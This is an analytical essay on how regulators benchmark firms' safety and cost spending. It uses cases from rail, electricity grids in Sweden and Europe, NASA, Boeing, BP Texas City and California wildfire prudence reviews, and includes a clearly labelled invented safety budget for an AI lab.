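The operator spends 28% less than the modelled total. Before accusing it of underspending, the assessor should find out which assumptions the gap depends on. If inspection costs £200 per kilometre, the modelled total falls to £25.3 million, which is still well above what the operator spends. If there is only one serious defect for every 20 km inspected, the modelled total falls to £17.7 million, which is less than the operator spends. The verdict depends on the defect rate, which the assessor can check by surveying a sample of the track.

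A gap that remains after these tests may mean that the operator is skipping inspections or that it has found a cheaper way to do them. Ofwat faced the same ambiguity over pipe renewal. Someone therefore has to check whether the operator is carrying out the inspections. The model also does not establish that four inspections a year are enough to keep the risk of derailment acceptable.

### Model companies in Chile, Brazil and Spain

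Electricity networks suit this method because engineers know what the output is and what most of the equipment costs. Chile has used model companies for a long time. Jamasb and Pollitt (2007) recount in *Reference Models and Incentive Regulation of Electricity Distribution Networks* that its regulator sorted 36 distribution companies into six classes and built one model for each. The modellers took a real company from each class and optimised it. This saved much work, but considerable differences in performance remained among the real companies. Around 2004 Brazil's regulator used an engineering model on a larger scale, to work out what the costs of 61 distributors should have been given the layout of their networks.

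Spain used software to model the five large distributors that supply 97.5% of its electricity. *Cost Benchmarking in Energy Regulation in European Countries* (Schweinsberg, Stronzik and Wissner, 2011) describes how it worked. The software took the coordinates of every customer and of the substations that feed the network, worked out the street maps from them, and searched for the layout with the lowest total cost of construction, maintenance, lost energy and power cuts. It could design a network from scratch or extend the existing one to meet new demand.

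Each company agreed its starting revenue for 2009 with the economics ministry, and the agreements only partly followed the regulator's calculations. The model served as an opening position in a negotiation, which is how Pollitt thinks benchmarks often work in practice.

An efficient firm may also be able to spend less than the modelled cost. Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell found in 1999 that real Spanish distributors operated and maintained their networks more efficiently than the theoretical firms meant to set the standard. Jamasb and Pollitt explain that this can happen because real firms find ways to combine activities and trade one cost against another that a fixed design leaves out, and because a model can include a new technique only after someone has invented it. A firm that spends less than its model may therefore be more efficient than the model rather than negligent.

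### Sweden's imaginary networks

Sweden went further than the others and modelled a separate hypothetical network for each of its distribution companies, which numbered more than 250 when the market opened in 1996. The regulator began using its Network Performance Assessment Model in 2003 to judge whether the previous year's charges had been reasonable.

Each company reported where its customers were and how much power they used. The software connected them by the simplest possible network, with a single path to each customer, and priced it from a standard catalogue of equipment costs. It then simulated breakdowns. Where a spare line or transformer would save customers more in power cuts than it cost, the software added one. The model thus worked out for itself how much reliability was enough, using the kind of marginal comparison that Gordon and Loeb apply to security. Wallnerström and Bertling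 (2010), in *Laws and Regulations of Swedish Power Distribution Systems 1996-2012*, give the formula for the resulting value:

$$\text{modelled value} = C_{\text{network}} + C_{\text{spare}} + C_{\text{admin}} + C_{\text{losses}} + C_{\text{upstream}} - C_{\text{outages}}$$

The first two terms are the simple network and its spare capacity. The next three cover administration, energy lost in the wires and costs outside the company's control, such as fees to the high-voltage grid. The last is a deduction for companies whose customers had more power cuts than the model predicted.

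A company's "charge grade" was its revenue divided by the model's value for its service. The threshold for investigation was a grade of 1.3 for 2003, 1.2 for the next two years and 1.1 for 2006, according to Jamasb and Söderberg (2009), in *Yardstick and Ex-post Regulation by Norm Model*. A company that collected 125 million kronor for a service the model valued at 100 million would have avoided investigation for 2003 but not for 2004.

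The regulator demanded repayments from several companies for every year from 2003, and the companies went to court. They objected that the model left out the history of their networks. A company might still have to pay for lines to districts where demand had fallen, but the imaginary network contained only what current customers needed. The companies also argued that the results were not robust enough to meet the legal requirement that charges rest on objective criteria. One of the serious simplifications was that nobody checked the flow of power through the spare lines, so the imaginary network could include lines too small to carry the electricity its customers wanted.

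Such a flaw is dangerous in court. In 2024, Per Agrell, who co-wrote *Regulatory Benchmarking*, gave the German regulator a list of tests for cost benchmarks. A benchmark should be feasible, meaning a real firm could achieve it. It should also be free of bias between firms, insensitive to bad data, and repeatable, so that another equally skilled team would get the same answer. Agrell puts feasibility first because a failure there can invalidate the whole method and every ruling that relies on it.

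Swedish appeals could take up to 12 years. The cases about 2003 alone would have taken the courts several years, and each new year of charges brought more cases. In late 2008 the two sides settled for the whole period from 2003 to 2007. Fewer companies had to make repayments, and the sums were low compared with the original demands. NS Energy, a trade news site, reported that one large company, Fortum, would repay €2 million to about 465,000 customers in Stockholm, or a little over €4 each, and give up price increases worth €9 million on the west coast. These sums were negotiated, so they do not measure how far Fortum's charges had exceeded a reasonable level.

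In January 2009 the regulator formally abandoned the model. In the system that replaced it in 2012, the regulator still set standard prices for network components, about 650 in all, but applied them to the equipment that companies actually owned. For operating costs, it started from each company's audited accounts and required every company to cut the costs it could control by 1% a year.

Jamasb and Söderberg later found that average prices fell overall while the model was in force, and that investor-owned companies with poor grades cut their costs. Investor-owned companies that had beaten their models raised both prices and costs, treating the benchmark as a target when it was intended as an upper limit on cost. They had room to do so, since a company with a grade of 0.9 in 2003 could have increased its revenue by more than 40% before reaching the threshold. They also seem to have let power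 cuts last longer.

The same researchers first judged, in their working paper, that the model's imaginary networks captured the main features of the real ones. In the published version, *The effects of average norm model regulation*, which covers 138 networks from 2000 to 2007, they concluded that the imaginary networks were not adequate representations. Agrell and Grifell-Tatjé (2016), in *A Dynamic Model for Firm-Response to Non-Credible Incentive Regulation Regimes*, studied 128 distributors from 2000 to 2006 and found a sharp slowdown in productivity, along with falling profitability and efficiency. They argue that a firm's effort to cut costs depends partly on whether it expects the regulator's method to last.

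Sweden had good data, standard equipment and well over a hundred companies on which to test its model. An assessor with only one firm would have no other companies to test a model on, and might have little good data.

### How firms can game a benchmark

A firm can also improve its position without making any useful change to its operations. Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2004) simulated this in *Strategic behaviour under regulatory benchmarking*, using data on 28 electricity distributors in the north-eastern United States. They used a frontier method to compare each distributor's operating costs with those of the cheapest firms, given the electricity it delivers, its number of customers and the length of its lines. In the simulation, an inefficient firm has five years to bring its costs down to the efficient level, but the regulator never requires it to catch up by more than 8% a year. Every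 firm must also cut its costs by another 1% a year to keep up with technical progress.

They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change before the review | Efficiency score | Effect on allowed operating costs over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 5 inflates its costs by 5% | 67.6% to 64.3% | +3.6% ($13.3 million) |
| Firm 5 inflates its costs by 10% | 67.6% to 61.4% | +8.7% ($31.9 million) |
| Firm 3 inflates its costs by 10% | stays at 100% | +10.0% ($21.2 million) |
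| The regulator puts fixed weights on the outputs | Firm 3 falls from 100% to 87.4% | −7.5% for firm 3 ($15.9 million) |
| Firms 3 and 5 merge | 100% and 67.6% become 91.5% | +10.1% for the merged firm ($58.5 million) |

Padding is profitable because it raises the starting point at once, while the tougher target takes effect gradually. Very inefficient firms gain even more. Firm 2 scores only 38.1% and already faces the maximum cut of 8% a year, so a worse score cannot increase the cut, and the firm keeps all of a 10% increase. The merger is profitable because firm 3 was one of the efficient firms that made firm 5 look expensive. Merging removes firm 3 as a separate standard, and the combined firm scores well although neither firm has saved any money.

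These calculations show what firms could gain, not what the 28 distributors did. But the researchers also surveyed eight electricity regulators, all of whom had seen what looked like gaming, through shifting costs between accounts and trying to influence the method. Two mentioned mergers. Jamasb and colleagues admit that deciding what counts as gaming takes some judgement, since much of it is legal and a firm may have honest reasons for preferring one method to another. Britain's energy regulator put the cost of the information lost through mergers at £32 million and reduced the merged firms' revenue to match.

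The merger trick doesn't work against a reference cost model, because no rival's costs set the standard. Padding shouldn't work either if the unit costs come from outside the firm, but they often don't. Sweden's catalogue of equipment costs came from a voluntary collaboration among the distribution companies, and Jamasb and Pollitt doubted that it could remain an independent source in the long run. In Chile, where the models started from real companies, Di Tella and Dyck found that distributors' costs fell in the first years after each price review and rose again before the next. For a firm with no peers, the best source of unit costs may be its own accounts, in which case it has the same reason to inflate its costs.

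Lobbying over the method may even be easier when a company has its own model. When the simulated regulator put fixed weights on the outputs, firms 1 and 2 gained slightly and firms 3 and 5 lost, so a company asking for such a change could expect opposition from others. But a company with its own model takes nothing from its rivals when it wins a concession, as Jamasb and Pollitt point out, so they have little reason to object. If it has no rivals, the regulator has to spot the problem alone.

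A firm suspected of underspending on safety can still move costs between accounts, but it gains by moving them in the opposite direction from an electricity company. The electricity company wants its necessary costs to look high because they determine what it can charge, whereas the firm wants the modelled requirement to look low and its own safety spending to look high. An AI lab, for example, could argue for a short list of required tasks while counting ordinary product testing as safety work.

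### An invented budget for an AI lab

The following budget, including its ranges, is invented and describes no real lab. It applies the railway method to five kinds of safety work. The imagined lab has to test each major model for dangerous capabilities before release, screen users' sessions for misuse, protect its model weights from theft and keep a team ready to deal with incidents. It also has to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers intend.

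| Line | Volume | Unit cost | Cost ($ million) | Possible range ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 5 major releases | $8 million | 40 | 20–80 |
| Monitoring | 20 billion sessions | $0.003 | 60 | 30–120 |
| Security | 200 staff | $500,000 | 100 | 50–200 |
| Incident response | 40 staff | $500,000 | 20 | 10–40 |
| Alignment research | 200 researchers | $2 million, including compute | 400 | 100–2,000 |
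| Overhead and contingency (25%) | | | 155 | |
| Total | | | 775 | |

Suppose the lab actually spends $600 million on all this, which is $175 million less than the model requires. The assessor tests the assumptions, as with the railway:

| Assumption changed | Total required ($ million) | Lab's $600 million is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 775 | too little |
| All four other lines at the bottom of their ranges | 638 | too little |
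| All four other lines at the top | 1,050 | too little |
| Only research at the bottom | 400 | more than enough |
| Only research at the top | 2,775 | less than a quarter of what is needed |

Plausible changes to the estimates for evaluations, monitoring, security and incident response don't alter the verdict, even if all four change together. But changing the research estimate alone can make the lab's spending look generous or grossly negligent. With the other estimates at their central values, the lab's spending matches the model's total if the lab needs 130 alignment researchers, so the verdict depends on whether it needs more or fewer.

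The result depends on giving research a much wider range than the other lines, which is reasonable because the others are easier to estimate. An assessor can count releases and sessions, and the lab can measure what it costs to monitor them, as OpenAI has done for some of its own monitoring. The other lines still involve choices. The cost of security, for example, depends heavily on whether the lab has to keep out a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Once someone has made that choice, engineers can list the necessary controls and price them.

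Nobody can draw up such a list for alignment research. Railway engineers know roughly how repairing a cracked rail affects the chance of a derailment, and the Swedish software could calculate how many power cuts a spare transformer would prevent. No engineering standard relates a number of researchers to a reduction in the risk from an AI system. Fifty people might find a method that works, or a thousand might fail to, so the assessor can know exactly what a researcher costs without knowing how many the lab needs. Agrell's test of repeatability requires two equally skilled teams to reach the same figure, but here one could honestly choose $100 million and the other $2 billion.

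Adding the research line to the others therefore produces a total that looks far more precise than it is, so it is better to report the other four separately. With their share of overhead and contingency, those four come to $275 million, or about $138 million if every line is at the bottom of its range. These figures would need frequent revision, because a model of this kind always reflects the technology of the recent past and the cost of testing and monitoring AI can change within months. But if a lab spent only $100 million on the four lines, an assessor could ask which tests, sessions or attackers it had left out, without first deciding how many researchers it should employ.

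## Borrowing comparators from other countries, other industries or the firm's own past

Real organisations know what their work costs, whereas the hypothetical firm in a reference cost model has never operated. An assessor who finds no peers at home may therefore prefer to borrow a comparator from elsewhere. The assessor could compare a national grid operator with its counterparts abroad, or a space agency, which has no domestic peers, with organisations in other industries that also manage technology that kills people when it fails. Almost any firm also has its own accounts from earlier years to compare against.

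Analysts who compare firms in different countries must assume that, once they have adjusted for wages, terrain and similar conditions, the remaining cost differences come from how well the firms are run. Those who compare industries must assume that the feature under study, such as who controls the safety budget, works the same way despite the different machinery. Those who compare a firm with its own past must assume that its task hasn't changed and, if they are judging adequacy, that it used to spend enough.

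### Comparing Europe's electricity grids

Transmission operators carry electricity over long distances at high voltage, and most European countries have only one. The Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER), an association of national regulators, hired the consultancy Sumicsid to compare them across borders. CEER and Sumicsid's *Pan-European cost-efficiency benchmark for electricity transmission system operators* (2019), usually called TCB18, covers 17 operators in 15 countries.

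The operators own very different equipment, so cost per kilometre of line would be a poor measure. Sumicsid's engineers instead gave each type of equipment a weight that reflects what it normally costs to build and run, and added everything up into a "normalised grid". An invented example with two operators and simplified weights shows why this matters:

| | Weight | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
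| Overhead line (km) | 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Underground cable (km) | 6 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Transformers | 20 | 70 | 250 |
| Normalised grid (units) | | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Yearly cost | | €350 million | €1,250 million |
| Cost per km of line and cable | | €68,600 | €125,000 |
| Cost per normalised unit | | €50,000 | €62,500 |

B costs 82% more than A per kilometre but only 25% more per normalised unit, because it has far more cable and more transformers. If A sets the standard, B's efficiency score is 50,000/62,500, or 80%, so B should be able to do its job for 80% of what it spends.

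The actual measure has one part for running costs and one for construction:

$$\text{normalised grid} = \sum_a N_a w_a + \sum_a n_a v_a\,\alpha(r, T_a)$$

Here $N_a$ is the number of assets of type *a* in use and $w_a$ is their weight for running costs. $n_a$ is the number still within their standard life, and $v_a$ is their weight for construction. The factor *α* turns a construction cost into equal yearly payments over the asset's life, $T_a$, at an interest rate *r* of 3%. A line that cost €100 million and should last 60 years therefore counts as about €3.6 million a year. Sumicsid rebuilt each operator's actual capital costs in the same way from its investments since 1973, so that national accounting rules would not distort the comparison.

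To account for other differences, CEER and Sumicsid left out tasks that only some operators perform, such as running undersea cables, and costs that depend heavily on the country, such as land and taxes. They adjusted the wages in running costs to a European average. For terrain, they used satellite maps and public databases, because they had found in an earlier study of gas networks that asking operators to describe their own conditions encouraged strategic answers.

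The final model compared total cost with three things: the normalised grid adjusted for land use, the capacity of the transformers, and the length of the lines weighted by the share of steel towers and of the stronger towers needed where a line changes direction. The normalised grid alone explained 95% of the variation in cost, but a large grid costs more than a small one however well its operator runs it. A quarter of the cost figures were below €63 million a year and a quarter were above €304 million, so a measure of size could explain most of the variation and still be far off for any one operator.

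### Safety costs that did not count

Operators could also claim that the model overlooked a special condition. To succeed, the condition had to be outside the operator's control, lasting, not already covered by the model and large enough to matter, which meant roughly 5% of the relevant costs. Eight operators made 25 claims. The steering group rejected 16 and investigated nine, none of which became a separate factor in the model. Three of the rejected claims concerned safety or resilience:

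| Operator | Claim | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Statnett (Norway) | Stricter safety and environmental standards raise the cost of investment | Common to other operators, and the model allows for the age of assets |
| REE (Spain) | Fire safety requires frequent inspection, maintenance and pruning | Several operators have similar duties |
| TenneT (Germany) | The risk of a blackout requires diesel generators at every substation | Too small, and other countries have them too |

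These are sensible reasons if the aim is to measure efficiency. Granting an allowance only to the operators that asked for one would have been unfair to others with the same duty. But operators with the same duty may not fulfil it equally well. Suppose an operator with a score of 80% spends 6% of its budget on pruning trees near its lines. If it pruned half as often, its normalised grid would stay the same, its costs would fall by 3% and its score would rise to about 82.5%.

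A measure of service quality might have exposed such a saving, but the model doesn't include one. CEER twice asked operators to suggest a measure and received few replies. Two neighbouring operators proposed, among other things, the rate of injuries during construction. CEER thought reliability was the most promising measure, but found that countries did not record it consistently enough. TCB18 therefore shares this weakness with Ofwat's allowances for pipe renewal.

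### Results and objections

The average score for 2017 was 89.8%, which implies that the operators could have saved about a tenth of the costs in the comparison. The lowest score was 67%. Eight of the 17 operators scored 100%, but four of these were so extreme that Sumicsid did not use them as benchmarks for the others. CEER and Sumicsid found the number of perfect scores unsurprising, given the small sample and three cost drivers. They considered the estimate of potential savings very conservative.

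The operators disagreed, and all 17 joined in commissioning a review. Oxera's *A critical assessment of TCB18 electricity* (2020) concluded that regulators could not use the scores in their existing form. Oxera recalculated them under other assumptions, changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the model | Largest change in an operator's score |
|---|---|
| Adjusting more costs for national price levels | 40 percentage points |
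| Using other measures of the equipment | 39 percentage points |
| Changing how cost should vary with size | 30 percentage points |
| Counting running and capital costs separately | 17 percentage points |

The dispute over prices matters for any foreign comparison. Sumicsid had adjusted only the wages in running costs, which Oxera put at 5.9% of total cost on average. If steel towers and building contractors cost more in one country than in another, the model would count the difference as waste. CEER and Sumicsid had already argued that adjusting construction wages would treat national building markets as closed, whereas good practice is to buy across borders. They also tested such an adjustment, treating as much as a quarter of investment as local labour. The average score moved by less than 1%, but individual scores moved by between −9 and +3 percentage points. The two sides were adjusting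 different things, so their figures do not directly contradict each other. The changes in individual scores matter more than the average to a regulator setting one firm's revenue, because it needs that firm's score.

Oxera also found that the model compared some operators with others as little as a twelfth of their size. When Oxera applied a statistical method that allows for random noise, it found no significant inefficiency. But with only 17 operators, this method could easily miss real waste, and CEER and Sumicsid had rejected it as their main tool because they had too little data. The result is therefore better evidence that the scores are uncertain than that the operators are efficient.

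Both consultancies had paying clients with an interest in the answer. In a second round, paid for by the operator TenneT, Oxera's *Assessment of Sumicsid's TCB18 response* (2021) reported that Sumicsid had acknowledged several errors but still described its data as of very high quality. One error, which affected the years 2013 to 2016, understated weighted line length by 15% on average. The published scores used 2017 data, so this error could have distorted the choice of model more than the scores. Outsiders could check little of this because the operators had not agreed to share their data.

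### What happened when a regulator used the scores

TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and part of the German one, argued that the study favoured operators whose equipment is nearly all at extra-high voltage. Sumicsid's *A note on additional analyses for TenneT TSO in TCB18* (2021) gave TenneT a score of 79% even without the comparators the company disputed. The Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), used the international comparison to set TenneT's revenue for 2022 to 2026.

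A Dutch court annulled that decision in July 2023. ACM's *Gewijzigd methodebesluit transporttaken TenneT 2022-2026* (2023) records that the court ordered ACM to set the efficiency parameter at 1, which meant treating TenneT's costs as fully efficient. The order prevented ACM from using the comparison to cut TenneT's allowance, but it did not establish that TenneT wasted nothing.

The uncertainty remained in the successor study, TCB21. Sumicsid and CEER's *TCB21 Transmission System Cost Efficiency Benchmarking, Individual Report* (2024) scored TenneT with four models, and the results ranged from 71.65% to 84.53%. On a cost base of €1 billion, that range equals €129 million. According to CEER (2024), only four of the 16 electricity operators, including TenneT, agreed to exchange data with one another.

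These studies were voluntary, and some national regulators stayed out. ACER's *First step towards mandatory EU-wide cost efficiency comparison of gas transmission operators* (2025) explains that European law now requires a comparison of gas operators. This should at least stop countries from opting out. ACER, the EU's agency for cooperation between energy regulators, has until August 2027 to publish the first results.

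### One utility in Trinidad and Tobago

A regulator with a single utility can use foreign comparators more cautiously. The Trinidad and Tobago Electricity Commission supplies the whole country. Its regulator, the Regulated Industries Commission, proposed in the consultation paper *Benchmarking* (2005) to compare it with utilities in the Caribbean and elsewhere, with its own record, and with estimates built up from individual tasks. No single method would decide the outcome. The regulator estimated that over 90% of the utility's costs were sunk or unavoidable, so even if a foreign utility spent 20% less, that would not show how much this one could save within a five-year price period.

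The utility's own record was also ambiguous, since an assessor could use it to argue that the utility had become more efficient or less so, depending on the measure. Between 1999 and 2003 its operating cost, after inflation, rose by 4.3% per customer and by 15% per kilometre of line, but fell by 7.6% per unit of electricity sold. The regulator wrote that all three fell, which its own table contradicts. The figure per kilometre is also doubtful, because the utility could not supply past line lengths and the regulator used the 2004 length for every year.

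### NASA and the nuclear navy

No foreign space agency was flying anything like the Space Shuttle, so NASA looked to another industry. In 2002 its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, a former Secretary of the Navy, set up an exchange with two US Navy programmes. One, SUBSAFE, certifies that a submarine's hull and seawater systems will keep the sea out. The other, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion from design to disposal. The exchange produced its first report, on SUBSAFE, in December 2002. Six weeks later the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch, and all seven crew members died.

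The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report compared spacecraft with Navy submarines, noting that both operate in hostile surroundings, depend on complex and dangerous systems and carry out missions of national importance. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. The last was the Thresher, with 129 people aboard. The Navy then created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, and had not lost a certified submarine by the time of the report. At the earlier rate of one every three years, it would have lost about 13 over those four decades. Chance can hardly explain the difference, but submarines also improved in other ways, which may account for part of it.

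The Board looked more at who controlled the Navy's money and rules than at how much the Navy spent. The Navy manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule could not waive a technical requirement without approval from separate technical authorities, and separate safety staff checked compliance. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled its own cost, schedule, technical requirements and waivers, and the safety organisation meant to check the programme depended on it for funds. Naval Reactors also insisted on hearing minority opinions and had used NASA's 1986 Challenger disaster to train thousands of its people. The Board found NASA's methods of learning from past failures informal by contrast.

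The Board compared NASA with its own past and found that the shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, which left little margin for unexpected problems. But none of the Board's recommendations set a sum for safety spending, and the Navy's budgets could hardly have supplied one. The Navy operated a large fleet of vessels every day, while NASA launched a handful of experimental craft a few times a year, so a figure per submarine or per reactor could not have been usefully applied to a shuttle.

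The Board instead recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and waivers, funded directly by NASA headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. NASA opened an independent Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 and gave its chief engineer a separate technical authority before shuttle flights resumed in 2005. It later moved much of this authority to its field centres, but kept the authority's funding separate from the programmes the engineers oversee.

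This comparison is more persuasive than a comparison of budgets because it assumes less. It requires only that a safety officer in either organisation will find it harder to object when the person who wants to proceed also pays for the officer's department. However, the Board chose the Navy's programmes for their success. Other organisations might have had equally independent safety staff and still suffered disasters, and a study of two successful programmes would not reveal them.

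### The firm as its own comparator

Comparing a firm with its own past avoids the problems of exchange rates, terrain and different machinery. ACM moved in this direction after its defeat in court. Oxera's *ACM's ontwerpmethodebesluiten voor de netbeheerders van de gas- en elektriciteitsnetten* (2025) describes the draft method for 2027 to 2031 that ACM published in September 2025. ACM would stop comparing operators' total costs to fix revenue in advance. It would instead adopt a form of cost recovery and look for signs of waste by comparing indicators, such as cost per task, with each operator's own average over the previous three years, with other operators, or both.

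A moving average can conceal a slow decline. Suppose a firm cuts its spending on inspections by 3% every year. Each year's spending will be about 6% below the average for the previous three years, which may look like a modest saving. After ten years, spending will have fallen by 26%, and the comparison will still show a gap of 6%. A fixed starting year would reveal the decline, but the assessor would have to decide whether spending was adequate in that year. The same difficulty arises with any fast-changing firm, including an AI lab, whose work this year may barely resemble its work three years ago.

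### Boeing's $455 million

The US Justice Department used a comparison with Boeing's past spending to set a minimum for its future spending. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator, and agreed in 2021 to defer prosecution if Boeing improved its compliance programme. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement.

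Under a plea agreement two months later, Boeing was to admit guilt, pay a further fine of $243.6 million, accept an independent monitor and spend at least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality over three years. That is about $152 million a year, reportedly about 75% more than Boeing had planned, which implies an earlier plan of roughly $87 million a year.

Boeing's earlier plan was a poor baseline for judging the 75% increase, because the department had just concluded that the company's existing programme was not good enough. The new minimum of $152 million was generous if Boeing needed $120 million a year, but less than a third of what was required if it needed $500 million. The minimum was 0.2% of Boeing's 2023 revenue of $77.8 billion, but nobody had established what share an aircraft maker needs to spend, so that percentage does not show whether the sum was adequate. The sum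 also covered three loosely defined activities, so Boeing might have met part of the requirement by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

Victims' relatives objected that the agreement was too lenient, and their lawyers argued for a far larger fine and closer supervision. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement in December 2024 because of its provisions on the monitor, including the court's small role in the selection and the use of diversity criteria. He did not cite the size of the safety budget as a reason.

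In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. The new agreement kept the $455 million spending requirement and the fine, and added $444.5 million for the victims' families. It also replaced the independent monitor, who could have reported on what the money achieved, with a compliance consultant whom Boeing would hire. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he thought the agreement did not secure enough accountability to protect the flying public.

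### Budget cuts at Texas City

BP had a warning in its own history at its Texas City refinery. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2007 that Amoco, the previous owner of BP's refinery, had cut costs and failed to invest during the 1990s. After the two companies merged, BP set a target in 1999 of cutting the refinery's budget by 25%, and another 25% for 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. Together, two 25% cuts would leave 56% of the original budget. An assessor who started the comparison in 2004 would have seen only the second cut, and would have measured it from a level that was already too low.

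BP had made a longer comparison itself in 2002, when an internal review of the refinery's history linked its problems with reliability and the condition of its equipment to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. This was a good use of the firm's own past because the reviewers connected the fall in spending to the state of the equipment, which is the step that Ofwat's method lacked.

But the refinery's rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, was low, and this reassured managers. In 2007, an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker reported on BP's five American refineries. It found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The two kinds of risk have different causes, so measures that prevent falls and cuts, such as handrails and gloves, don't stop a tower from overflowing.

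The Baker panel drew more cautious conclusions about BP's spending than the Chemical Safety Board did. It found that BP had not always provided the resources needed to control these larger risks, but it lacked enough information to conclude that BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs. These findings are compatible, because a general cut of 25% can leave safety work short of money even if no manager ever refuses a specific safety project.

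### Hindsight bias

Anyone who reads these budgets today knows that the refinery exploded, and this knowledge makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski tested it in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) with a case about a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Some participants judged the decision in advance, and about three-quarters of them thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Others were told that a flood had happened, and most of them thought the city was negligent for not taking the same precaution. They also estimated a higher probability of flooding than the first group did.

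Accident reports can mislead in a similar way, because investigators study the firms that had accidents. Suppose deep budget cuts raise a refinery's yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Of 100 refineries that made such cuts, only about two or three would have an explosion within five years. Investigators would find budget cuts behind each of those explosions, but they would not visit the 97 or 98 refineries that cut just as deeply and had no explosion. The cuts are dangerous because they make an explosion five times as likely, but it would be wrong to infer from the accident reports that cuts this deep usually end in disaster.

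The best protection against hindsight is evidence written before the accident. Texas City has an unusual amount of it. The internal review dates from 2002, and in January 2005, two months before the explosion, the consultancy Telos reported from a survey of the refinery's workers that many of them feared a catastrophe. ACM's draft method for Dutch grid operators contains a similar safeguard. According to Oxera, ACM would disallow a cost as evidently inefficient only if the operator should have avoided it, given the circumstances and what it could have known beforehand.

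## Reviewing prudence and risk reduction per dollar: California's electric utilities

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also judges past decisions by what a company could have known, and it has made shareholders pay hundreds of millions of dollars as a result. It oversees three large private electricity companies: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E). Three firms are enough for Shleifer's yardstick formula, but a company with low costs and few fires may simply have easier terrain. Wildfire is the greatest danger from California's power lines. A line's chance of starting one depends on the wind, the vegetation below and the age of the equipment, and the damage depends on how many homes lie in the fire's path.

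The CPUC therefore judges each company's wildfire spending mainly on its own merits. Its risk framework, updated by the *Phase 4 Decision* (2025), requires a utility to estimate the probability and consequences of accidents from its own data wherever it has any. The companies' accounts would be hard to compare in any case. Ava Community Energy, a local power supplier whose customers pay for PG&E's wires, says in *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) that PG&E's cost categories are inconsistent from one rate case to the next, which makes it hard for outsiders to track even one company's spending.

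### The prudent-manager standard

After a fire, the CPUC decides whether the utility's customers or its shareholders should pay for the damage. Customers pay only if the utility was prudent. The standard in the CPUC's *Decision Denying Application* (2017) requires that the utility used reasonable judgment given what it knew or should have known, and that it expected to get the result at the lowest reasonable cost consistent with good practice, so the test partly covers efficiency. In 2017 the utility had to prove that it had more likely than not been prudent.

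The case concerned three fires that SDG&E's equipment started in October 2007. Claims and legal fees cost the company $2.4 billion, of which insurance covered $1.1 billion and other firms paid $824 million. SDG&E asked to charge customers $379 million of the remainder, or about $1.67 a month on a typical household bill for six years. The CPUC examined each fire separately and denied the entire request.

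The largest, the Witch fire, began when a power line short-circuited for the third time that day. The faults came at 8:53 a.m., 11:22 a.m. and 12:23 p.m., and each time automatic equipment switched the power back on after ten seconds. SDG&E argued that faults are common on windy days, that its switching policy was normal in the industry, and that the line served remote homes that needed power. The CPUC replied that a fire-weather warning had been in force since before dawn, that another wildfire was already burning nearby, and that the line had faulted more than once on only nine days in 24 years. SDG&E had also known since 2001 that automatic switching could ignite vegetation.

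The timing makes this a closer case than the refusal suggests. An engineer needed about an hour and a half to locate a fault, so one who started after the second fault would have finished half an hour too late. To prevent the fire, SDG&E would have had to start looking after the first fault or cut the power after the second. The CPUC also criticised the company for taking six and a half hours to shut down the line, but about three of those hours came after the fire started. Hindsight bias could easily make two faults on a windy morning look more alarming than they did at the time.

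The evidence on the Guejito fire is less open to this objection. A cable company's wire touched an SDG&E line that hung 3.3 feet away, although safety rules required about six feet. SDG&E had inspected the poles that summer without noticing the problem, and it had no record from the previous six years showing that the gap was ever wide enough. SDG&E argued that the mistake proved only that it was not perfect, but the CPUC answered that checking a measurable distance once in six years does not require perfection.

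The Rice fire shows how much the burden of proof can matter. In July, an inspector marked a sycamore for trimming within three months, but SDG&E had not trimmed it when a limb fell on a line on October 22. The company said that the limb had a hidden defect and that trimming would not have removed the limb. The CPUC found that the evidence on how the limb had grown was inconclusive, and it ruled against SDG&E because the company had not proved its case.

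When SDG&E asked the CPUC to reconsider, it pointed out that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had found it prudent over the same fires and let it recover all the costs under federal control. Fox Business' *San Diego utility can't pass 2007 fire costs onto customers* reported the same complaint. SDG&E had an obvious interest in the comparison, but the two regulators did disagree. One likely reason is that the federal regulator presumes a utility was prudent until someone raises serious doubt, whereas the CPUC treated SDG&E's failure to prove its prudence as enough to make any charge to customers unlawful.

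### How AB 1054 moved the burden of proof

In 2019 California adopted a similar presumption in AB 1054. In FindLaw's text of the law, current to January 2025, a utility with a valid state safety certificate counts as having acted reasonably unless an opponent creates "a serious doubt", which the utility must then dispel. A utility without a certificate must still prove from the start that it acted reasonably. Under the law, more than one course of action may be reasonable, and the CPUC may split the cost between customers and shareholders, considering factors such as wind and humidity.

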